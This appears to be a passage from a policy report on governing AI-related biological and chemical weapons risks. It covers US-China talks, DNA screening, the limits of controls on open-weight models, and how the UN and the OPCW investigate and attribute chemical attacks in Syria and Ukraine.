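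American officials also hoped to compare methods of testing advanced models. These could easily include tests of biological knowledge, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not mention such tests when he described the plan in November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing test questions would also be delicate, because a good question about weapons reveals what its writer knows.

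Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* saw no major breakthrough, but reported that China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, a change of tone from September, when he had seemed reluctant to accept any new ones. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

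### Biological proposals for the talks

Unofficial discussions have been much more specific about biology. The non-profit INHR and the Center for a New American Security organised an international group that includes American and Chinese experts. The group published 20 proposals in *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*. It asks governments to screen synthetic DNA orders, consider giving the Biological Weapons Convention a source of expert advice on AI, and share information about threats. The 15 endorsing organisations include Tianjin University's biosafety centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

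These endorsements show that respected institutions in both countries find an agenda on biological risks acceptable. They do not commit either government, and many of the proposals are only for governments to "consider" something. The screening proposal would not need a treaty on AI and biological weapons, which James Lewis may be right to see as unachievable.

ChinaTalk contrasts DNA screening with arms control. In an arms control agreement, a state that disarms while its rival cheats ends up weaker, so each insists on verifying the other. A country that requires DNA screening benefits even if the other country does nothing, because screening makes an attack or an accident at home less likely. Each can therefore pass its own law, show the other how it works and hope the other does the same.

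This is a persuasive reason to begin, but verification would still be necessary. The coverage calculation shows that each country remains exposed to the other's worst supplier. If China passed a law but did not enforce it, American screening would still stop fewer determined buyers than the law would suggest. Checking is at least practical here, because nobody would have to open a military laboratory or hand over an AI model. Both governments could agree to let testers place harmless mock orders with suppliers in either country and publish how many got through.

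### What remains controllable after an open release

Nearly all controls on AI developers depend on the developer controlling access to its model, which it can no longer do once it publishes the weights. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The estimate is of general ability, and the gap in biology could be larger or smaller. If the estimate is roughly right, a company that restricts a dangerous ability in a closed model delays wide access to it by about four months, unless developers of open models restrict it too.

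The release itself changes what each safeguard can do:

| Control | Closed model on the developer's servers | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | The developer can keep improving it | Users can alter their own copies |
| Filters and monitoring | Cover every request | Work only where a hosting company runs them |
| Banning a user | Possible | Impossible for a private copy |
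| Withdrawing the model | Ends access | Stops some new downloads but leaves existing copies |
| Checks on DNA, chemicals and laboratories | Apply to any design | Apply to any design |

Some control over the use of open models is still possible, because the largest ones need expensive computers and many people use them through a hosting company. Governments could require hosting companies to run the same filters as the original developers. This would cover ordinary users, including many who would misuse a model only if it were easy, but a well-equipped group or a state could avoid the filters by running its own copy.

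A developer's most valuable decisions therefore come before release. It can test the model as if every safeguard were gone, since any user might remove them. It can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that users can get less of it from the model. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, and Britain's AI Security Institute found that a small model trained this way still lacked the dangerous knowledge after a good deal of later retraining. The model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, and it is uncertain whether the method works as well for much larger models, which may be able to infer what was left out of their training data.

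The EU AI Act applies to open-weight models. It exempts them from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Providers of models that do pose systemic risk must carry out the same tests before release, whether or not the weights are open. If the Commission later found a model too dangerous, it could fine the provider and order it to withdraw the model. The order would not affect copies already on private computers, and a foreign developer that gives its models away may have little money in Europe for the Commission to collect.

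Release rules also need support from China, where companies publish many of the strongest open models. ChinaTalk reports that leading Chinese models do about as well as Western ones on tests of biology with military uses but have much weaker safeguards. The INHR and CNAS group and its Chinese endorsers suggest that governments consider limiting access to the parameters of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. A narrow rule like this has a better chance of being adopted than a general limit on open models, because Beijing promotes open models abroad and many poorer countries rely on them. It would also cover some of the specialised design tools that the EU Act misses.

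Governments cannot recall AI models that have already been published, so checks on physical supplies matter more as open models improve. These checks are arriving slowly. The new US screening policy will not be in full force until October 2027, eleven months after the White House issued it, which is nearly three times the estimated time by which open models lag behind closed ones.

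## Investigating alleged use and responding to it

A chemical or biological attack leaves mostly physical evidence, such as sick people, contaminated soil or part of a munition, whether or not AI helped to design the agent. Investigators use this evidence to establish whether someone used a weapon, and then who did. Governments find it easier to agree on which chemical was used than on who used it, so they often give these two jobs to different bodies.

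### Who can ask for an investigation

The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism is a procedure for sending experts to investigate an alleged chemical, biological or toxin attack. The General Assembly established it in 1987, during the Iran-Iraq war. The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF, 2026) describes it as the only international mechanism available for investigating an alleged biological attack. Any UN member can request an investigation if it has convincing enough evidence. The Secretary-General alone decides whether to start one, so no permanent member of the Security Council can veto it.

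Under UNODA's *Appendices to the Secretary General's Mechanism*, the requesting state should describe what made it suspicious, such as an outbreak of a disease not normally found in the area. It should also give dates and a timeline, and it may name a suspect. The Secretary-General then picks a team from a roster of experts nominated by governments. The team goes to the victims and the site of the alleged attack, whether or not anyone has declared a facility there. But it can enter only if the government that controls the area agrees.

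For chemical attacks, governments can also turn to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). If an attack involves a state outside the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the UN can investigate with the OPCW's help.

| | Secretary-General's Mechanism | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological and toxin | Chemical, including toxins |
| Who may ask | Any UN member | Any member of the CWC |
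| Who goes | Experts from the roster, for one mission | Mainly the OPCW's own inspectors |
| Access | The host government must agree | Members must admit a formal investigation |
| Laboratories | Those that governments have nominated | Designated laboratories that pass regular tests |
| Naming the attacker | Not part of its 2013 mission to Syria | Only where members have given it that task |

Governments have mostly avoided the OPCW's formal procedure for investigating alleged use. The OPCW created a special mission for Syria, and in Ukraine it has responded to requests for technical help.

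### How samples become evidence

Investigators collect soil, plants and munition fragments, take blood or urine from victims, and interview witnesses and doctors. They seal and number each sample and record everyone who handles it. This record, the chain of custody, makes it harder for an accused government to claim that someone added the chemical later.

The OPCW's director-general then chooses two designated laboratories, which analyse the samples independently. After the OPCW's third visit to Ukraine, in 2025, both found the tear gas CS in grenades collected near a border guard post and in the soil and plants around them. According to the OPCW (2025), they also found very low levels in soil about 15 metres away and on the frame of a wrecked drone. Related traces in several places are harder to fake than a single contaminated grenade.

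In a war, problems with the chain of custody often begin when samples are collected. Sermet Sezigen, a Turkish professor, told the OPCW's working group on chemical forensics that heat, a lack of refrigeration and shortages of sampling kits can ruin samples before they reach a laboratory (OPCW's *Summary of the Fifth Meeting* (2025)). He recommended using hair and dried blood, which keep without cooling, and training local health workers to take them. This would cost little, and local staff usually reach victims well before foreign inspectors do.

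### Readiness for a biological attack

By July 2026 governments had nominated 649 qualified experts, 139 expert consultants and 102 laboratories for the UN roster, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). These experts have other jobs and would come together only for a mission. UNODA has run seven basic courses for them since 2022, and the latest, in Johannesburg, had 16 participants. If the others were of similar size, about 112 people, or 17 percent of the qualified experts, have taken the course. That is enough for a mission if the right specialists are among them and can leave at short notice.

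Most of the training depends on voluntary contributions. Canada helped pay for nearly every course that UNODA held or planned in 2026, so the programme could shrink quickly if one or two donors stopped contributing. UNODA also planned a pilot simulation exercise in Brindisi, Italy, from 30 November to 4 December.

The OPCW regularly tests its designated laboratories, but no equivalent worldwide system exists for laboratories that would analyse germs for the UN. A hostile government could easily dispute a result from a laboratory that had never passed such tests. Germany funds a network, RefBio, in which laboratories can compare their methods. UNODA paid for four laboratories from four countries to attend its workshop in May 2026.

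A biological investigation would also be harder than a chemical one. People may fall ill days after a release, in several cities, and the team would first have to rule out a natural outbreak. The Mechanism has never handled a biological case under its present rules. It could probably send a competent team, but no one has shown how quickly the team could reach a conclusion or how many governments would accept it.

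### Syria from 2013 to 2018

In March 2013 the Syrian government asked the UN Secretary-General to investigate an attack near Aleppo, which it blamed on rebels. France and Britain reported other incidents, and the UN and the Syrian government argued for months about where inspectors could go. The inspectors reached Damascus on 18 August. Three days later, rockets carrying sarin hit the nearby suburbs of Ghouta and killed more than 1,400 people by some counts. The inspectors got there within a week, despite sniper fire on their convoy, and confirmed that the weapon was sarin. Their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired it.

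Syria joined the CWC that autumn under threat of American air strikes and gave up the stocks it declared. Reports of chlorine attacks began the next spring. The OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission, which could establish whether someone had used chemicals but could not name the attacker. In August 2015 the Security Council, including Russia, unanimously created a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW. It was to identify perpetrators, organisers and sponsors wherever the Fact-Finding Mission had found that use was at least likely.

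In October 2017 the joint investigators held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed the extension of their mandate three times that autumn, and it expired in November. The following June, CWC members, none of whom has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify attackers in Syria. The OPCW then created an Investigation and Identification Team, which has published five reports.

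| Investigation | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UN mission, 2013 | 7 | Sarin confirmed in Ghouta, use likely in four other cases, no attackers named |
| OPCW Fact-Finding Mission, since 2014 | More than 70 | Use certain or likely in about 20, no attackers named |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2015-17 | 11 | 4 attributed to the government, 2 to the Islamic State |
| OPCW Investigation and Identification Team, since 2019 | 7 reported on | 6 attributed to the government, 1 to the Islamic State |

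The two bodies with authority to name attackers have attributed 13 attacks, ten of them to the government. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, counts about 217 government attacks, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics. If that figure is right, international investigators have attributed fewer than 5 percent of them. The gap partly reflects different standards of proof, and investigators also chose cases with good evidence. But a commander who ordered one of these attacks had little reason to expect an official report to identify his forces.

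The team's work can take years. Its fifth report, from January 2026, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped a chlorine cylinder near Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people whom the team could identify. Al Wakeel News' *تقرير صادم عما ارتكبه الأسد في حماة عام 2016* lists the evidence, including interviews, sample analysis, computer modelling, satellite images and maps of the front lines. This was the first time Damascus had cooperated with the team.

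### What Syria and Russia objected to

Syria and Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame, and that the 2018 vote turned a technical body into a court. Supporters replied that the convention lets its members review compliance and act on violations. The team also does not convict anyone. The supporters' reply is convincing, especially because Russia had just used its veto to block action through the Security Council, the route it preferred.

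Their objections to the samples were stronger. Inspectors could not safely visit Khan Shaykhun, so rescue workers and other local people collected much of the material, and Russia said this broke the chain of custody. But the Syrian government also supplied samples from the site, which also contained sarin. The joint investigators compared impurities in the sarin with material from Syria's stockpile and found that they matched.

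The hardest dispute concerned Douma, near Damascus, where investigators identified 43 people who died in April 2018. Russia said rebels had staged the attack. Leaked papers showed that some people who had worked on the case for the OPCW doubted that two gas cylinders had fallen from an aircraft. The Investigation and Identification Team examined this possibility, with modelling by outside experts, and concluded in 2023 that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinders. Russia still rejects the finding.

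HeadTopics reports that Russia made a new complaint in 2026, alleging that OPCW staff had destroyed alleged evidence in Syria before taking samples. If true, that could weaken a criminal case about particular munitions, but it is a poor argument against the existence of the hidden weapons, because the government that inherited them acknowledges them and wants to get rid of them.

### Suspension and return

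In April 2021 the CWC's members suspended Syria's right to vote and to sit on the OPCW's Executive Council, a penalty the OPCW had never imposed on a member before. The decision followed the finding that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on Latamenah in 2017. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, and China, Iran and Russia were among those opposed.

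Assad kept his undeclared weapons anyway, and cooperation began only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. Within about a year, OPCW teams had made eight trips to 23 sites, Syria's delegate told the Security Council (United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*). In August 2026 the teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first declared weapons destroyed in Syria since 2014. By November the new government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Investigators may now be able to check their earlier findings against the old government's records.

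The 2021 decision had made the return of Syria's rights depend on completing a list of measures, which would have taken years. In *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), OPCW members let the Executive Council restore the rights earlier, but stated that this set no precedent. The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026. Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, counts 67 states that backed the proposal. The members were right to be flexible, because a government that opens its predecessor's secret sites should get something in return before inspectors have reached all of them.

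### Ukraine

In May 2024 the OPCW said that neither Ukraine nor Russia had sufficiently substantiated its accusations of chemical attacks. Ukraine then asked the OPCW for technical help, starting with samples it already held from an incident near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024 (OPCW (2024)). Reports on three visits, the last in June 2025, confirmed the presence of CS, which the CWC bans in warfare, but did not identify who had used it. According to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, OPCW staff explained that their task was to check whether the grenades came from the front line, not to trace them further back.

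In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation of the Illinka attack. Quell (2026) reports in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* that the investigation is the first to connect the chemicals found in Ukraine to the Russian military. It relies partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel, which investigators say shows a drone dropping the grenade. They also traced this type of grenade from a Russian state factory to a military arsenal and then to units at the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results of its investigation*.

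Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, answered that the Telegram post was a fabrication from a fake channel that no longer exists, and that no one can verify the documents (TASS's *Russian experts could evaluate Kiev's report on chemical incidents if warranted*). The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero had already told the conference that OPCW staff had confirmed that Ukraine's methods met the OPCW's own standards. That endorsement is meaningful, but it covers the procedure, and the conclusions still come from one side in the war.

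An investigation by the OPCW would carry more weight. On 25 November, 34 countries and the EU called for the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia*. The Security Council would not have to approve. Under the 2018 decision, a member investigating an attack on its own territory can ask the OPCW for expert help in identifying the attacker. Russia says it requested a technical mission of its own in July 2025 over alleged Ukrainian use of chloropicrin and other chemicals, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. The OPCW should examine those claims just as carefully, because that would make it harder for Russia to call the process one-sided.

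Laboratories have confirmed CS in only a few of the more than 14,000 incidents that Ukraine alleges. In one month in autumn 2024, the Ukrainian army identified the chemical in 15 of 323 recorded cases, partly because the detectors it needed cost $100,000 to $600,000 each (The Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*).

### What AI would add to an investigation

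No published investigation of a chemical or biological attack appears to have relied on records from an AI company. If an attacker had used a hosted model, its logs might show who asked for a design, when, and what the model produced. The best evidence would be an exact match between the model's output and the agent used, because a long genetic sequence is very unlikely to match by chance. A conversation about toxins would prove little. Even an exact match would identify only an account, which someone might have stolen or opened under a false name.

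Some of the methods that investigators might use already work, at least in part, while others are only proposals:

| Evidence | What people have done | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Impurities in a chemical agent | Compared sarin from an attack with a government's stock | A large shared database that AI tools could search |
| Isotopes within a molecule | Measured distinctive patterns in medicines and pesticides | Enough data to trace warfare agents this way |
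| Style of engineered DNA | Matched published designs to the laboratories that made them | A way to recognise a laboratory that publishes nothing |
| AI company logs | Found and closed suspicious accounts | A duty to keep the logs and a procedure for sharing them with investigators |
| Cloud laboratory records | Logged customers' orders for the laboratory's own use | The same duty and procedure |

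The best-known test of the DNA method was a public contest in 2020, in which programs had to predict which of about 1,300 laboratories had built a piece of DNA. The best programs included the right laboratory in their top ten predictions about 95 percent of the time. But they had been trained on a public collection that contained other designs from every laboratory in the contest, and it would not contain designs from a secret weapons laboratory.

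Chemical matching has a similar problem. Forensic scientists express the strength of a match as a likelihood ratio. They divide the probability of the findings if two samples have the same origin by their probability if the origins differ. Anders Nordgaard of the Swedish police's forensic centre explained to the OPCW working group how to combine this with other evidence:

Odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

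Suppose other evidence puts the odds that an agent came from a certain government's stock at 1 to 4. Chemists then find a type of match that occurs in 90 percent of samples with the same origin and in 0.9 percent of unrelated ones. The likelihood ratio is 100, so the odds rise to 25 to 1, a probability of about 96 percent.

The 0.9 percent figure has to come from tests on many unrelated samples, but the working group found that reliable reference data on chemical warfare agents are lacking. If the chemists had only ten unrelated samples and none matched, the true rate of chance matches could still be as high as 26 percent. The likelihood ratio might then be only about 3.5, and the probability 46 percent. AI cannot supply the missing samples. The working group wants a large machine-readable database, but governments would have to contribute data on agents that some would rather not discuss.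 The group also agreed that an expert should make the final assessment, whatever software the laboratory uses.

A new agent with no reference sample would slow investigators down but would not necessarily stop them. Chemists can often work out the structure of an unfamiliar molecule, although they need more time and material than for a known one. Scientists can sequence a virus's genome even if nobody has seen the virus before. If the genome has no plausible natural ancestor, someone probably designed it, but that does not show who designed it.

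### Requests across borders and forged evidence

An investigator who needs an AI company's logs usually has to go through the government of the country where the company is based. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention is a useful model because it lets one member ask another to preserve computer data quickly, for at least 60 days, while the requesting member prepares a formal request. The United States belongs to the convention, but China and Russia do not. It also serves police and prosecutors, not UN or OPCW inspectors. If the attack took place in a country outside the convention, that country's government would have to rely on slower legal channels.

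Records need to be preserved quickly because international investigations are slow. The finding on Kafr Zeita came more than nine years after the attack, and few companies would keep ordinary users' conversations that long. Governments could require AI companies and cloud laboratories to preserve relevant records as soon as the Secretary-General or the OPCW opens an investigation. Courts could decide later who may read them. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer, logs will help only if the police seize the computer.

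AI also makes false evidence easier to produce, though governments fabricated it before AI. In 1952 China, North Korea and the Soviet Union accused the United States of germ warfare in Korea, and Soviet documents that emerged in the 1990s describe how officials fabricated evidence. In 2022 Russia asked the Security Council to investigate alleged American-backed military biological laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia, while three members voted against and ten abstained.

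Chat logs are particularly easy to forge because they are only text, so investigators should get them directly from the company, never from the government making the accusation, and compare them with payment records and physical evidence. The quarrel over the Telegram video shows that a guilty government can also dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. Such denials will sound more plausible as fakes improve, and soil samples and factory records will matter more when people stop trusting video.

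### Whether attribution deters

Plans to deter biological attacks often include attribution. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) devotes a chapter to it. Attribution can deter attackers only if they expect investigators to identify them and expect to face consequences.

Syria's government seems to have expected little punishment. In 2016 the joint investigators blamed its air force for three chlorine attacks. Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions in February 2017, and the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun followed in April. The United States responded with a missile strike, and it struck again with Britain and France after the chemical attack on Douma in 2018. International investigators have not attributed any later attack to Assad's forces. The strikes may have contributed to this, but Assad was also winning the war by then and needed gas less. Syria did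 not lose its vote at the OPCW in The Hague until 2021, so that penalty cannot have contributed.

Individuals may have more to fear in the long run. In 2023 French judges issued an arrest warrant for Assad over the Ghouta attack. A higher court annulled it in 2025 because he was head of state when it was issued, but he had since lost power, and judges issued a new one. He lives in Russia, out of their reach. His case should still worry officials elsewhere who have no such refuge.

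The consequences for Russia have been modest. Britain and the United States have imposed sanctions on its chemical defence troops, their commander and related research centres, and the EU has extended its chemical weapons sanctions regime to 2031. Russia has also repeatedly failed to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council. According to Ukraine, Russia gains a military advantage by using chemical agents to drive defenders out of trenches into the open, where drones and artillery can hit them.

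Ukraine's figures suggest that exposure did not stop the attacks. It had recorded more than 4,600 cases when the OPCW first confirmed CS in November 2024, more than 12,500 by March 2026 (Ukraine (2026)) and more than 14,000 by November 2026. That is about 490 a month in the first period and 190 in the second. The recent fall may not be real, because the totals are rounded and Ukraine may have changed how it counts. Russia can also protect itself, as it once protected an ally, by vetoing any Security Council sanctions, so its opponents have to act through the OPCW, the General Assembly and their own laws.

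A state without a protector on the Council would have more to lose. Private attackers have the most to fear, since no government is likely to defend them and ordinary police can arrest them. Identifying them quickly may prevent a second attack even if the threat of being identified did not deter the first.

### What a regional body could do

States in a region can prepare for an investigation without the Security Council's permission. They could promise in advance to admit a team from the Secretary-General's Mechanism within, say, 48 hours of a request. This would give the Mechanism something like a right of entry there, and a similar promise might have prevented the months of argument that delayed the 2013 mission to Syria. A government could still break its promise, but its neighbours would then have good reason to suspect it was hiding something.

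Regional teams could also collect evidence before it disappears. Hospitals could keep kits for taking dried blood and hair samples, and trained officers from several countries could seal the samples and hand them to the UN or the OPCW. This might help in Sudan, where the government faces allegations of chemical weapons use and Britain has been urging it to complete a national investigation and share the results. Few people outside Sudan will trust the government to clear itself, but experts from other African countries could join an investigation more easily than Western ones.

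After a finding of use, a regional organisation can suspend a member or restrict trade with it. The UN Charter requires the Security Council's authorisation for regional "enforcement action", which governments generally take to mean military force. The EU already sanctions people and organisations for chemical attacks outside Europe without a Security Council vote. Such sanctions work better if the violator depends on the region for trade or banking.

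Regional bodies can lose interest, too. The Arab League suspended Syria in 2011 over its violence against protesters and readmitted it in May 2023, when Assad had still not accounted for his chemical weapons and the OPCW's suspension remained in force. A regional body that wants its penalties to count should decide beforehand what a violator must do to return, such as opening suspected sites and handing over records. It could still make an exception for a new government, as the OPCW's members did for Syria.
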